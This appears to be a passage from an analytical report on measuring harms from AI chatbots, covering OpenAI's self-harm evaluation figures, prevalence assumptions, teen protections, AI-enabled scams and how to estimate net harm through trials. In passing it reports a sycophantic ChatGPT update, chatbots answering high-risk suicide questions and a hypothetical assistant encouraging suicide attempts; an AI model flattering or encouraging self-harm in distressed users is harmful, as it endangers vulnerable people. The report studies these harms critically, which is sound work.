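OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. An old model will do badly on a test made from its own mistakes, so the next model's improvement on that test will tend to look larger than its improvement in ordinary use.

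The researchers' failure rates imply that bad replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 version of October 2025, but clinicians who compared the two models on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers. With the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation would have fallen by roughly 20% to 30% from 2024 to 2025, instead of 44%, and total harm would have more than doubled.

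The size of the gain also depends on the version of the test. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score for handling users who express an intent to harm themselves had risen from 0.874 for the August version to 0.933 for the October version. In the GPT-5.1 system card, published the next month, OpenAI scored both versions at 0.893. The October version was still clearly better on requests for instructions.

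The assumption of a constant 60% failure rate for the first 19 months is another weak point. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model several times in that period, including the sycophantic update of April 2025. If replies got worse that spring and better in the autumn, a comparison of yearly averages would show only a decline.

The prevalence figure comes from a single estimate in October 2025, which the researchers applied to both years. If it is wrong by the same proportion in both, the trends don't change. But people who used chatbots in early 2024 may have differed from the hundreds of millions who joined later. If more than 0.25% of users in 2024 had shown signs of suicidal planning or intent, the total number of harmful replies would have fallen from 2024 to 2025. A different prevalence would not change harm per conversation, because it would affect exposure and harm equally.

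The researchers also applied OpenAI's prevalence and failure rates to every other chatbot, although companies' products clearly differ. The news site 404 Media described a study in which ChatGPT answered high-risk questions about suicide directly 78% of the time, while Google's Gemini was less likely to give a direct answer to any question about suicide. These differences matter more for 2025 than for 2024 because ChatGPT's share of traffic fell. But even if other products had handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and failed 60% of the time throughout, the overall failure rate would have dropped to about 44%. It would have stayed at 60% only if the other products had become much worse.

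The best-supported conclusion is that exposure grew a great deal, since only an implausible change in users could offset such rapid growth in use. ChatGPT's replies probably also improved in late 2025. In addition to its test results, OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies about self-harm that did not fully meet its standards fell by 65% as it rolled out the new model and other safeguards. It is uncertain how much safer the average conversation became and whether total harm grew, although growth in total harm is plausible. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are not valid counts of harmful conversations, and the estimate shows very little about other companies' chatbots.

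Nobody outside the companies can yet properly extend the calculation to 2026. Exposure has kept growing, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, contains no new prevalence figure and no failure rate for ordinary use. It reports that safe responses in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%", which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

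Protections can also get worse over time. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its Teen mode in August 2026, and found that some protections had got worse. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent account, and no parent account received an alert.

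### Why cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. A yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon listed 117 breaches at these firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of the firm was unknown for most of the sector's breaches. No source recorded which attacks had involved AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated ones did.

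Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include every failed attack. Firms usually deal with those privately, and attackers don't publish their attempts. The researchers abstained because they had no reliable trend for either harm or exposure.

There is somewhat better evidence of harm from investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI). The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. But only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and many victims wouldn't know that a voice was fake. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of consumer fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation, so a modest rise in that percentage could produce the whole increase in complaints.

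To measure exposure, the researchers would have needed to know how many people saw such a scam, including those who ignored it. The number of American adults online is easy to find, at about 249 million, but it has hardly changed since 2023, so it can't be used to track the number of scams. The researchers thought exposure was probably growing faster than harm, but had no figures to support this.

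Abraham and colleagues did estimate exposure for deepfakes, using the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake programs on the software site GitHub as a proxy. They concluded that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at a higher level. Bookmarks measure interest in a tool rather than attempts at fraud, and the researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools. It is better to abstain from judging whether each scam attempt has become more dangerous than to rely on this proxy.

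It can be impossible to tell growing harm from growing use with single-purpose systems too. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine whether wrongful arrests due to facial recognition were becoming more common per search, because nobody systematically counts how many searches state and local police run.

### Harm compared with what?

Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis has to consider net harm, meaning the harm linked to AI minus the harm it prevents. Even a perfect count of harmful replies would not measure this, because it would not show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Researchers can compare self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads, but for chatbots they need to know what a distressed person would have done instead.

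If *N* people have access to an assistant, the net harm is:

net harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *p*₁ is the share of people who come to harm with access and *p*₀ is the share who would have come to harm without it. Suppose 100,000 distressed people use an assistant and 300 of them attempt suicide within a year, including 40 whom the assistant had encouraged to do so. If 350 would have attempted suicide without the assistant, it prevented a net 50 attempts, but if 280 would have, it added a net 20. A complete incident database would contain the same 40 cases in both scenarios.

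A net benefit wouldn't excuse those 40 cases, because the provider might have been able to prevent them without losing the benefit. But the net benefit would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to restrict such conversations altogether.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) provides some evidence about the alternatives people had, from a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems. They most often turned to AI because they saw downsides to telling another person, rather than because they couldn't get care. Without a chatbot, some might have told nobody, and others might eventually have confided in a friend. Those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more harmful chatbot behaviour, but the survey can't show how they would have fared without a chatbot.

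Collections of harm reports don't help with this comparison. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from affected people and those close to them, four of which describe a suicide. Every account reports harm, so the sample can't be used to estimate *p*₁ or *p*₀.

A randomised trial can supply both. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only completed assessments. Comparing the last two groups gives an estimate of how access to ChatGPT affects depression, anxiety and wellbeing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect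 on loneliness or social health, though its users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks.

Chatbots built for therapy may do some good. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten trials with 1,301 participants and finds a small to moderate reduction in depression, but eight trials found no clear effect on anxiety. These products follow a treatment method, so their benefits may not carry over to a general assistant.

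All of these trials are far too small to measure rare harms. To detect a rise in suicide attempts from 100 to 150 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group. It would also be unethical to assign suicidal people to an assistant that might encourage suicide.

Researchers could instead offer free access to a random half of a large population and compare everyone's outcomes, whether or not they accepted. But if the offer led only one person in five to start using the assistant, the difference between the halves would shrink to a fifth, and each half would need about two million people. When researchers can't randomise, they can compare people who took up chatbots with similar people who didn't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) makes this kind of comparison using social media data, though people who are already lonely may be more likely to adopt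 a companion.

Providers are in the best position to run large trials. OpenAI, for example, could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users a few months early and compare hospital admissions between the halves among those who consent. This would show the company how much harm the safeguard prevents and whether it is worth keeping, but not the effect of having an assistant at all. The average could still mislead, because a change might help most lonely users slightly while making things much worse for people prone to delusions. The trial would therefore need enough of the latter group for a separate comparison.
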